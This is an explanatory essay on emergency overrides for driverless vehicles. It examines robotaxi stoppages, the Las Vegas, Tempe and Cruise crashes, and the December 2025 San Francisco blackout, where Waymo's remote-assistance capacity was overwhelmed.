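# Emergency overrides in self-driving cars and the case for requiring them when they are rarely used

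## What an emergency override is

An emergency override is any means by which a person can stop, move or redirect a self-driving vehicle against the decision of its driving system, or when that system has made no decision. Examples include a cabin button that halts a robotaxi and a phone line that a firefighter can use to get a stalled robotaxi into a state where she can drive it away. People seldom use either. The reasons for a company to build, maintain and staff such a control anyway, and for the law to require it, depend largely on the type of control, because overrides differ a good deal in what they need in order to work.

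### Level 4 and the minimal risk condition

The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all the driving. It performs the dynamic driving task, which means steering, accelerating, braking and watching the road in real time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 text of its rules for autonomous vehicles, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination from that task. A person can therefore change where a vehicle goes without driving it, and some overrides work this way.

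The usual scale of driving automation has six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, published by the engineering standards body SAE. The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 matters most for overrides. At Level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a human must take over when it cannot continue. At Level 4, the ADS must handle its own failures, although it drives only within set limits, such as area, weather and time of day. A driverless vehicle needs at least a Level 4 system because no human is responsible for taking over.

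When such a system cannot continue the trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which California defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, tells its riders that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. J3016 also covers cases where the ADS fails altogether. The vehicle then follows a "failure mitigation strategy", which automatically brings it to a controlled stop, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021).

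Where the vehicle stops matters a great deal. In a 2022 post, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposed separating the condition an automated driving system (ADS) can reach given its own faults from the condition it should be expected to reach given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best any driver could do, so the two conditions are the same. If a collision with a deer knocks out critical sensors, the ADS cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and stopping in the lane may be the best it can manage. But the vehicle was physically able to reach the shoulder, so under this proposal the ADS has failed. Without some such distinction, any system that reliably stops somewhere would count as Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer be a meaningful category. The 2021 edition of J3016 does not make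 this distinction.

An override can help only if the car can still be driven. Nobody can drive the car with the broken driveshaft to the shoulder. But after the other car hit the deer, a person on the spot could see that the shoulder was clear and drive it there.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping ends the danger from the vehicle's own motion, but it does nothing about other traffic, and the stopped vehicle blocks a piece of road that somebody else may need.

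Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of self-driving cars that stopped and got in the way. About ten robotaxis halted at once in the travel lanes of North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not clear the road. In Austin, Texas, several pulled over as a sensible precaution during severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In March 2026, a Waymo in Austin obstructed emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, which Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* also reported. The collection draws on news stories and official hearings and deliberately selects problem cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often a stop does harm. It is good evidence that a vehicle can carry out its fallback as intended and still be badly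 in the way.

The harm can be hard to establish even in a single case. *San Francisco robotaxis* (Li, 2023) describes a fire department report on a traffic accident in August 2023. According to the report, an ambulance could not leave the scene at first because robotaxis from Cruise, General Motors' since-closed service, were not moving. The patient later died. Cruise disputed the department's account.

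In January 2026, a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix with a train approaching. The passenger got out, and the car then drove on down the tracks, according to NDTV's *Waymo Self-Driving Car With Passenger Inside Gets Stuck On Rail Track*. The transit agency reported no significant delay. In March 2026, another Waymo halted inside a level crossing in Austin, which the company described as a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres short of the tracks. Texas asks drivers to stay at least 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) away, according to Land Line.

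The most instructive case happened in San Diego in November 2026, when a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks as the barriers went down. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports a station guard's account that two passengers got out at once and the empty car then reversed, snapping the barrier arm and breaking its own rear window. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* attributes the escape to the car's own sensors. Waymo declined to answer questions, so it is unclear whether a remote employee was involved. A stop button would not have helped, because the car had already stopped and needed to move through a barrier that it should never touch in ordinary driving.

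Stopping a vehicle is also technically simpler than moving it. A stop order carries hardly any information, and the vehicle can carry it out with little more than its brakes. To move the vehicle, someone or something has to take over the dynamic driving task just when the ADS has given it up, and must first judge whether moving is less dangerous than staying. Kröger and Brettin (2026), who studied privately owned cars, stress in *Automated vehicles* that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available and need not be safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might end up in one, from flash ice to a lost radio link, and the right way out depends on the reason. European Union rules require confirmation that the cause is gone before the vehicle moves off, but Kröger and Brettin found no procedure for cases where the cause remains.

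### Who acts, and what the act does

Two questions sort most overrides: who acts, and whether the act stops one vehicle, moves one vehicle or redirects a fleet.

| Who acts | Usual effect | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Stops one vehicle | A rider feels sick and asks the car to pull over |
| Police officer or firefighter | Moves one vehicle | A firefighter drives a stalled robotaxi away from a hydrant |
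| Remote staff | Stop or move one vehicle | An employee at a screen tells a hesitating car that it may go round a parked lorry |
| Public official | Redirects a fleet | A dispatcher asks a company to keep its cars out of the streets around a fire |

Passenger stops come in a mild and a strong form. Waymo's *In-car features* describes a mild one, a "Pull over" control on the screen and in the app. After a rider uses it, the car looks for a safe place to stop unless the rider cancels. The ADS still chooses the place. The strong form is for emergencies such as a fire in the cabin or a threat from another passenger. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, recommended that commercial robotaxis always offer the strong form. Under its recommendations, the vehicle should first look for an immediately available spot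 outside the traffic lanes. If there is none, it should stop in its own path and stay there until someone such as the fleet operator releases it.

A police officer or firefighter more often wants the vehicle moved. In a manual takeover, the responder drives it away. In the arrangement Li described in 2023, the responder first called a 24-hour company hotline and asked the operator to put the car in "manual mode". A manual takeover requires a steering wheel and pedals, and that arrangement also required someone to answer the phone.

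News reports often confuse two kinds of remote staff. A remote assistant gives the ADS information, advice or a revised goal, and can alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, but the ADS keeps driving. A remote driver performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. SAE added both terms to J3016 in 2021, and the chair of its committee described this as one of the more important changes in that edition in an interview with SAE (2021). California later aligned its legal definitions with SAE's.

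After the Phoenix incident, a professor told a local station that Waymo's team could either drive such a car off the tracks manually or send it instructions to drive itself off, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle*. These two capabilities fail under different conditions. Instructions don't help if the ADS has shut down. A remote driver doesn't need a working ADS but does need a good radio link. Someone in the driver's seat needs neither, provided that the car will accept manual control.

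Public officials can act on many vehicles at once. In California, an official can send a company an emergency geofencing message, which instructs it to have its vehicles leave or avoid an area. The message changes the vehicles' routes but leaves the driving to the ADS, so it can keep cars away from a fire but cannot free one that has already stalled beside it. Regulators can also restrict a fleet. Mondo reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving. Such an order responds to a pattern of incidents and comes too late to help with a vehicle that is currently blocking a street.

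### Need, use and value

Arguments about rarely used overrides tend to confuse need, use and value. Need is the number of demands, which are occasions when an override is needed, whether or not anyone uses it. Use is the number of times somebody operates the control. Value is the harm the override averts when it works.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 shows how much the first two can differ. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo's cars, and 31 calls from dispatchers who wanted vehicles moved. Neither figure is a count of demands. The cars eventually completed their trips, so many of the stops may not have needed help. The 31 calls leave out cases where Waymo's remote staff acted without being asked, and cases where a driver or police officer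 was stuck behind a stopped car but called no one.

Many stops probably go unreported. The Assembly's paper quotes a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's county transportation authority argued that reported stops were likely a fraction of the total, because few people are out late at night and many would not think to call 911. Better data on need is coming, because California now requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the driverless vehicle or drive it. Companies must also state whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.

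A simple product ties the quantities together:

*harm averted = demands × share of demands on which someone tries the override × (1 − probability of failure on demand) × average harm averted per success*

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the override does not work when someone needs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a fleet need the override 200 times in a year, try it on 20 of those occasions, and find that it works 15 times. They did not try it the other 180 times, but the company's log shows only the 20 uses, which could make the override look almost unnecessary. A fleet where people needed the override only 20 times and tried it every time would produce the same log. Mistaken or malicious uses can also raise the count, so a high count does not prove that the override is needed.

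Neither count measures an override's value. Most stalled cars delay other people by a few minutes, while one in front of an ambulance might lead to a death, so a handful of demands could account for nearly all the harm. Using the product also means assuming that failure is equally likely in minor and serious cases, which is doubtful. A large outage strands many vehicles at once, which fills up the phone lines. During the power cut, one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

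### Reasons for and against a requirement

The first argument for requiring an override is that an automated driving system (ADS) will meet situations nobody designed it for, and its standard response, stopping, can itself do harm. People at the scene may know things the vehicle's sensors can't detect. A company also bears only part of the harm when its car delays an ambulance, so it may build less override capability than the public would want.

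One objection to requiring an override is the expense of building and testing the control and keeping people ready to answer. Another is that people may misuse it. The consortium that recommended a passenger emergency stop also proposed warning labels and a two-step action to deter careless or deliberate abuse, and in 2023 activists in California immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Attackers can also try to take over any channel that lets an outsider move a car. Finally, companies and regulators may rely on a human backup that will not perform. Kröger and Brettin expect errors by remote staff to become fewer with experience, but still think them rather likely, because staff sit idle for long stretches and then must suddenly make a difficult decision with incomplete data.

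## Three crashes that an override did not prevent: Las Vegas, Tempe and San Francisco

In three early crashes, someone had a way to override the vehicle, or at least a link to it, but the crash still happened. The Las Vegas shuttle trial ended in 2018, Uber rebuilt its test programme after a death in Tempe, Arizona, and Cruise's robotaxis no longer operate. The crashes still matter because the records let us compare how many seconds were available with how many a person needed to respond.

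### Las Vegas, November 2017

On 8 November 2017, a small automated shuttle carrying seven passengers and an attendant came upon a delivery lorry reversing towards an alley in downtown Las Vegas. The French manufacturer Navya had built the shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals. The transport company Keolis was running it on its first day of carrying the public.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, checked Navya's account against video from the shuttle. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle detected the lorry from 45 metres away and began to slow when it was 30 metres away. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle. At 3.1 metres, with the shuttle moving at about half a mile per hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop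 button. The lorry kept approaching while the attendant and passengers waved at the driver and the attendant slapped the window. Its front tyre hit the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped. The collision injured nobody and did only minor damage.

The stop button worked, turning off the motor, applying three kinds of brake and switching on the hazard lights. But the shuttle was already stopping, so the button changed almost nothing. The shuttle needed to back away or sound its horn, and the attendant could have made it do either with a hand-held controller on board. Keolis kept that controller in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin, and the attendant never fetched it. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis confirmed that policy. The attendant would presumably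 also have had to undo the emergency stop before he could move the shuttle, since the button had cut the motor.

Eleven seconds may have been too little time for the attendant to open the compartment, take out the controller, restart the shuttle and reverse it. If he had already been holding the controller, he could easily have sounded the horn, which is the example the NTSB gave. The agency blamed the collision mainly on the lorry driver, who had assumed that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed as a contributing cause that the attendant was not "in a position to take manual control of the vehicle in an emergency".

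When Keolis asked to import the shuttle, it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, that trained drivers would always be on board and in a position to take control if needed. The attendant was in place, but he did not have the controller at hand. After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available, which must have cost almost nothing. The shuttle went on to carry 32,827 riders before the trial ended.

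Navya's control centre in Lyon, France, was another possible override. Its staff could watch the shuttle live at any hour and were technically able to drive it remotely, but they never did because the network delay would have made that unsafe.

### Tempe, March 2018

Four months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own ADS struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber was testing the car with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. She could override the ADS at once by steering, braking or accelerating, or by pushing down a red knob on the console.

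The timings below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which is based on data from the car and footage from a camera facing the operator. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Time | Speed | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 s before impact | 44 mph | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
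| 5.6 s before | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman; the ADS classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s before | 45 mph | Classification switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s before | 45 mph | Lidar data lead to a new classification, "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 s before | 44 mph | Unknown object partly in the lane; the ADS plans to steer round it | Looking down |
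| 1.2 s before | 43 mph | The ADS predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s before | 41 mph | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the ADS plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s before | 39 mph | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | 37 mph | Disengaged | Brakes |

The ADS never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them. Each time the ADS changed its classification, it also discarded the object's past positions. Without that history, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was, or, when a classification lasted long enough, that it would travel along the neighbouring lane. So for about four seconds the ADS tracked the woman moving into the car's path without predicting a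 conflict.

The car's behaviour in the final 1.2 seconds followed from a deliberate design choice. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for a change in braking more abrupt than a set limit. In an emergency, the ADS suppressed braking for one second to check whether the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to act. Uber introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The ADS did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

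The car therefore braked least when a crash was certain. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it would have hit the woman at about 23 mph instead of 39 if the ADS had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, up to its own limit of 7 metres per second squared, with the braking building up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain physically tested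 the same model with a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

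### Why people stop watching

The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming television while supervising a test car, which plainly broke Uber's rules and was not a lapse that anyone might have made. But the agency also described her inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a person supervises a machine that nearly always works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so human backups tend to get worse as the ADS improves. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

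Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the Tempe crash.

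When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state's only requirement for how an ADS operated was that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, should direct its movement if necessary. This was a kind of override requirement, but Uber could meet it by putting a person in the seat, and the law did not require that person to watch the road.

Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he urged Congress to avoid the "moral crumple zone", in which human drivers take the blame for crashes that began with a technology fault. The Tempe crash only partly fits this description. The technology failed first, and Uber had removed several backup safeguards, but the company was paying the operator specifically to watch for such failures.

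Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018, and a year later it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends the supervisor a report when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. It also dropped the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and changed the ADS to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. The steering wheel, brake pedal and red knob had worked, so Uber improved the automatic safeguards and the measures for keeping people attentive.

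### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then "attempted to pull over", according to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and came to rest on top of her, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. First responders freed her, and she survived with serious injuries.

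The car dragged the woman 20 feet as it pulled out of the lane, which is usually the better way to stop. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, traced the decision to pull over to three errors listed in Carrier Management (2024): the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Exponent also judged that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

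Cruise paid for that analysis and for a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but General Motors' not at all. Koopman (2024), whose study of the crash relies mainly on the two reviews, notes that the published engineering report is redacted. These limits cast more doubt on the account of who knew what than on the basic sequence of stop, pullover and dragging. Cruise conceded that sequence even though it had strong reason to play it down.

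It is less clear what override anyone could have used. According to the California State Assembly's summary, the state's 2018 rules required a communication link between a driverless vehicle and a remote operator. The link had to report the vehicle's location and status and let the operator talk with passengers, but neither function stops a car. A state law passed in 2024, after San Francisco complained about robotaxis, added that a remote operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle.

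### How long the dragging lasted

A remote stop command would probably not have spared the woman much, because the dragging seems to have lasted only a few seconds. Accounts of the crash usually put the speed at about 7 mph. At a steady 7 mph, the car would have dragged her the 20 feet in 1.9 seconds. But it started and ended at rest, so if 7 mph was its peak speed and it sped up and slowed down evenly, the dragging lasted about 3.9 seconds. An error of 1 mph in the speed would change either figure by less than a second.

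The Tempe records give a rough idea of how quickly a person can respond with the controls directly in front of her. The operator looked up about one second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it, a delay of about 1.7 seconds. Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging.

A remote employee needs more time because video has to reach the employee's screen and the command has to travel back to the car. If we assume a quarter of a second for each, and the employee takes the same 1.7 seconds to respond, the car starts to brake 2.2 seconds after it moves off. By then the dragging is over if it lasted 1.9 seconds, and the car has covered about 12 of the 20 feet if it lasted 3.9 seconds.

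Even this assumes that an employee was already looking at the right car and immediately understood what was happening. An employee who had to wait for an alert and then took three seconds, as the Tempe operator did, would have started braking after 3.5 seconds at the earliest, when the car had almost stopped. The alert might also have misled the employee, because the car had misjudged the collision. Tandon and colleagues make a similar point about emergency scenes, where responders decide within seconds but can override a vehicle only through remote staff or by escalating to a manual procedure.

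A remote link is far too slow to stop a moving car, but a remote employee could still have helped if the car had waited. NHTSA records the defect, in Cruise's words, as an attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". If a car had to stay still after any collision with a person until an employee had checked the cameras and released it, the employee could take half a minute without the car making the injuries worse. However, a car would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump while it waited for an employee, and it would stay there if no one was available.

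### What the crash cost Cruise

Cruise had already agreed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles in August 2023 to halve its fleet, after its cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman.

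In November, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2023), further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise sent the corrected software to its supervised test cars over the air and said it would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and other bodies opened investigations. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human operator in California. General Motors later stopped funding the service, and in February 2025 Cruise announced that it would not return, though General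 Motors still uses the technology in its driver-assistance system.

Regulators were reacting both to the dragging and to what Cruise had told them or left out. But the case shows how much can depend on a very rare event. Cruise estimated that a similar one would recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. Large fleets drive enough for that rate to matter. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the California State Assembly's count. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet with the same defect would have, on average, about 0.6 to 6 such events over that distance.

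### Whether the crashes count against overrides

For collisions that unfold within a few seconds, a sceptic would be largely right to take these cases as evidence that human overrides are useless and that the money should go into better automation. Automatic braking would probably have saved the woman in Tempe, or at least slowed the car considerably before it hit her, and a rule requiring the car to stay still would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. A company that leaves out such safeguards because it expects a person to step in is relying on the weakest part of the system.

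These crashes are a much weaker argument against overrides in general. Agencies investigate crashes, so they seldom write a separate report on a takeover that works. The Tempe investigation records two. In one, the operator responded to the disengagement alert about 19 minutes before she failed to respond to the pedestrian. In the other, an Uber operator on an earlier test drive steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car instead. Two examples cannot establish a success rate, but they show that the same controls worked when the person was alert or had a timely warning.

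The failures also had different remedies. A controller within reach might have prevented the Las Vegas collision. The operator in Tempe already had a steering wheel in front of her, but monitoring her attention might have saved the pedestrian. In San Francisco, even a perfectly attentive remote employee would have been too late. A law that required only "an override" would have made little difference in Las Vegas or Tempe, because both vehicles had one. A useful requirement has to specify where the control must be, who must be paying attention to it and how quickly it must take effect.

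The time available matters most. A person has little chance of stopping a car that is about to hit someone in two seconds, and the shuttle's eleven seconds were borderline. When a robotaxi stalls in front of an ambulance, people often have several minutes to act, so reaction time hardly matters. The outcome then depends on whether someone answers the phone and whether the car's design allows anyone to move it.

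## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at the dark junctions long enough to hold up buses, an ambulance and fire crews. People had minutes to act this time, but so many cars needed help at once that Waymo's staff could not keep up.

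### Why the cars stopped

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted it to its much larger fleet.

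Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars had handled dark traffic signals from as early as noon without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in batches.

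Sam Cooper, who works on incident response at Waymo, told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that the company delayed canceling trips and pausing the service because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco adds that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return were too optimistic.

Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car is arguably only Level 3 if it waits for help in an active lane when a human driver would not. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car's request separately.

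### What Waymo and the city counted

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stopped. Its representative told the commission on 9 January that the number was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had 1,593 "stoppage events". The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

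That works out at almost two stops per vehicle. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Not every stop blocked a junction. Waymo's count includes cars caught in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and the company says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received. But the count leaves out shorter stops and gives no durations. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

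The city's figures come from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. Between 2 pm and midnight, the city recorded 42 separate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Staff were too busy to record every incident, so the true number was probably higher.

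Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, all of it on hold according to the California State Assembly and most of it on hold according to the city. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes.

Even so, the delays affected urgent work:

- **The substation fire.** At 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to arrive found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. Waymo dates the surge in requests to about 5 pm, so the surge does not explain this stop.
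- **An ambulance.** A crew dispatched at 5:14 pm got stuck behind a disabled Waymo. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- **A fire near Grant Avenue.** The city told self-driving car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, but a Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way there. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

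Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 pm and sent five messages over about three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The city's emergency management director said Lurie reached the company almost at once. The hotline had also failed dispatchers on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted.

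Accounts also differ on how many cars people had to move by hand. The Assembly's paper says the vehicles ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, which is true of most of them at best. Waymo reported that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops and that people retrieved the rest, which implies at most 63 retrievals. SFCTA gives at least 63, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes officials as saying more than 60. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way, so people had to clear fewer than that from traffic.

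Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. The small gap is unsurprising, since a firefighter who moves a robotaxi on the way to an emergency has little reason to report it.

### Why an average says little about staffing

On an ordinary day, robotaxis run into difficulty more or less independently. One gets stuck behind a parked lorry, and an hour later another stops at roadworks across town. A small team can support a large fleet because requests for help seldom coincide. In a power cut, many cars meet the same problem at the same time. This correlated demand barely shows in a yearly average, because even one terrible evening adds very little to the annual total.

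Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Waymo has not published the number of requests on 20 December or how long they took to answer, so the following example uses invented numbers. Assume that:

- ten remote assistants are on duty;
- each request takes three minutes of an assistant's time, so the team can handle 200 an hour;
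- the fleet makes 1,200 requests in a day.

| | Requests spread over 24 hours | All requests within one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 50 | 1,200 |
| Assistants needed to keep pace | 3 | 60 |
| Requests waiting when the hour ends | Almost always none | 1,000 |
| Wait for the last request | Almost always none | 5 hours |

With the requests spread out, two or three of the ten assistants are busy at any moment. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to estimate how often callers will have to wait, assuming that calls arrive at random. By that formula, about one request in 3,500 would have to wait here. A manager might well conclude from these figures that the team was too big.

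If the same 1,200 requests came within one hour, they would arrive six times as fast as the team could answer them, and the queue would grow throughout the hour. A car that asked for help 24 seconds after the surge began would wait two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event. The average wait would be two and a half hours. To keep pace, the company would need 60 assistants, nearly all of whom would be idle for the rest of the day.

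The example may also help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Cancelling new trips reduces future requests but doesn't help a car already waiting in a junction. The real situation was probably worse than the example in one respect, because a stuck car can trap others, which may then need help too. Smith warns that if a company sorts and assigns requests badly, delays can grow well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

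*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) had already used New York taxi data and Cruise's test reports to estimate how many remote operators a driverless taxi fleet would need if requests came in groups. For a fleet of 1,000, even the most extreme batches it considered required no more operators than cars. Sharing staff across a fleet therefore still made sense, but this finding is little reassurance about a company that has only one operator for every 43 cars.

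The gap would be much larger at national scale. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that if every vehicle in America drove itself, the country would have 19,072 remote drivers, based on ordinary demand. It estimates that a mass emergency would produce 147,000 requests, or nearly eight per driver.

Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that the surge of requests from its cars also delayed its answers to first responders on the hotline. A failure rate measured on quiet days would not have revealed the problem.

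### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars need remote help. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the fleet. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that in a regional outage the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights. The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should let it react sooner than in December. It gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

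In the queue example, eliminating five requests out of six would help as much as hiring 50 more assistants. It would also remove the wait for those requests entirely, which even a well-staffed team can't guarantee. However, Waymo introduced the confirmation check to keep its cars from entering junctions when they should not. If remote assistants were catching real mistakes, the cars will now make some of them.

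### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

Two later stoppages had different causes, so they test whether fixing the cause of one stoppage is enough to prevent others. They don't directly test how Waymo's cars now behave at dark traffic signals.

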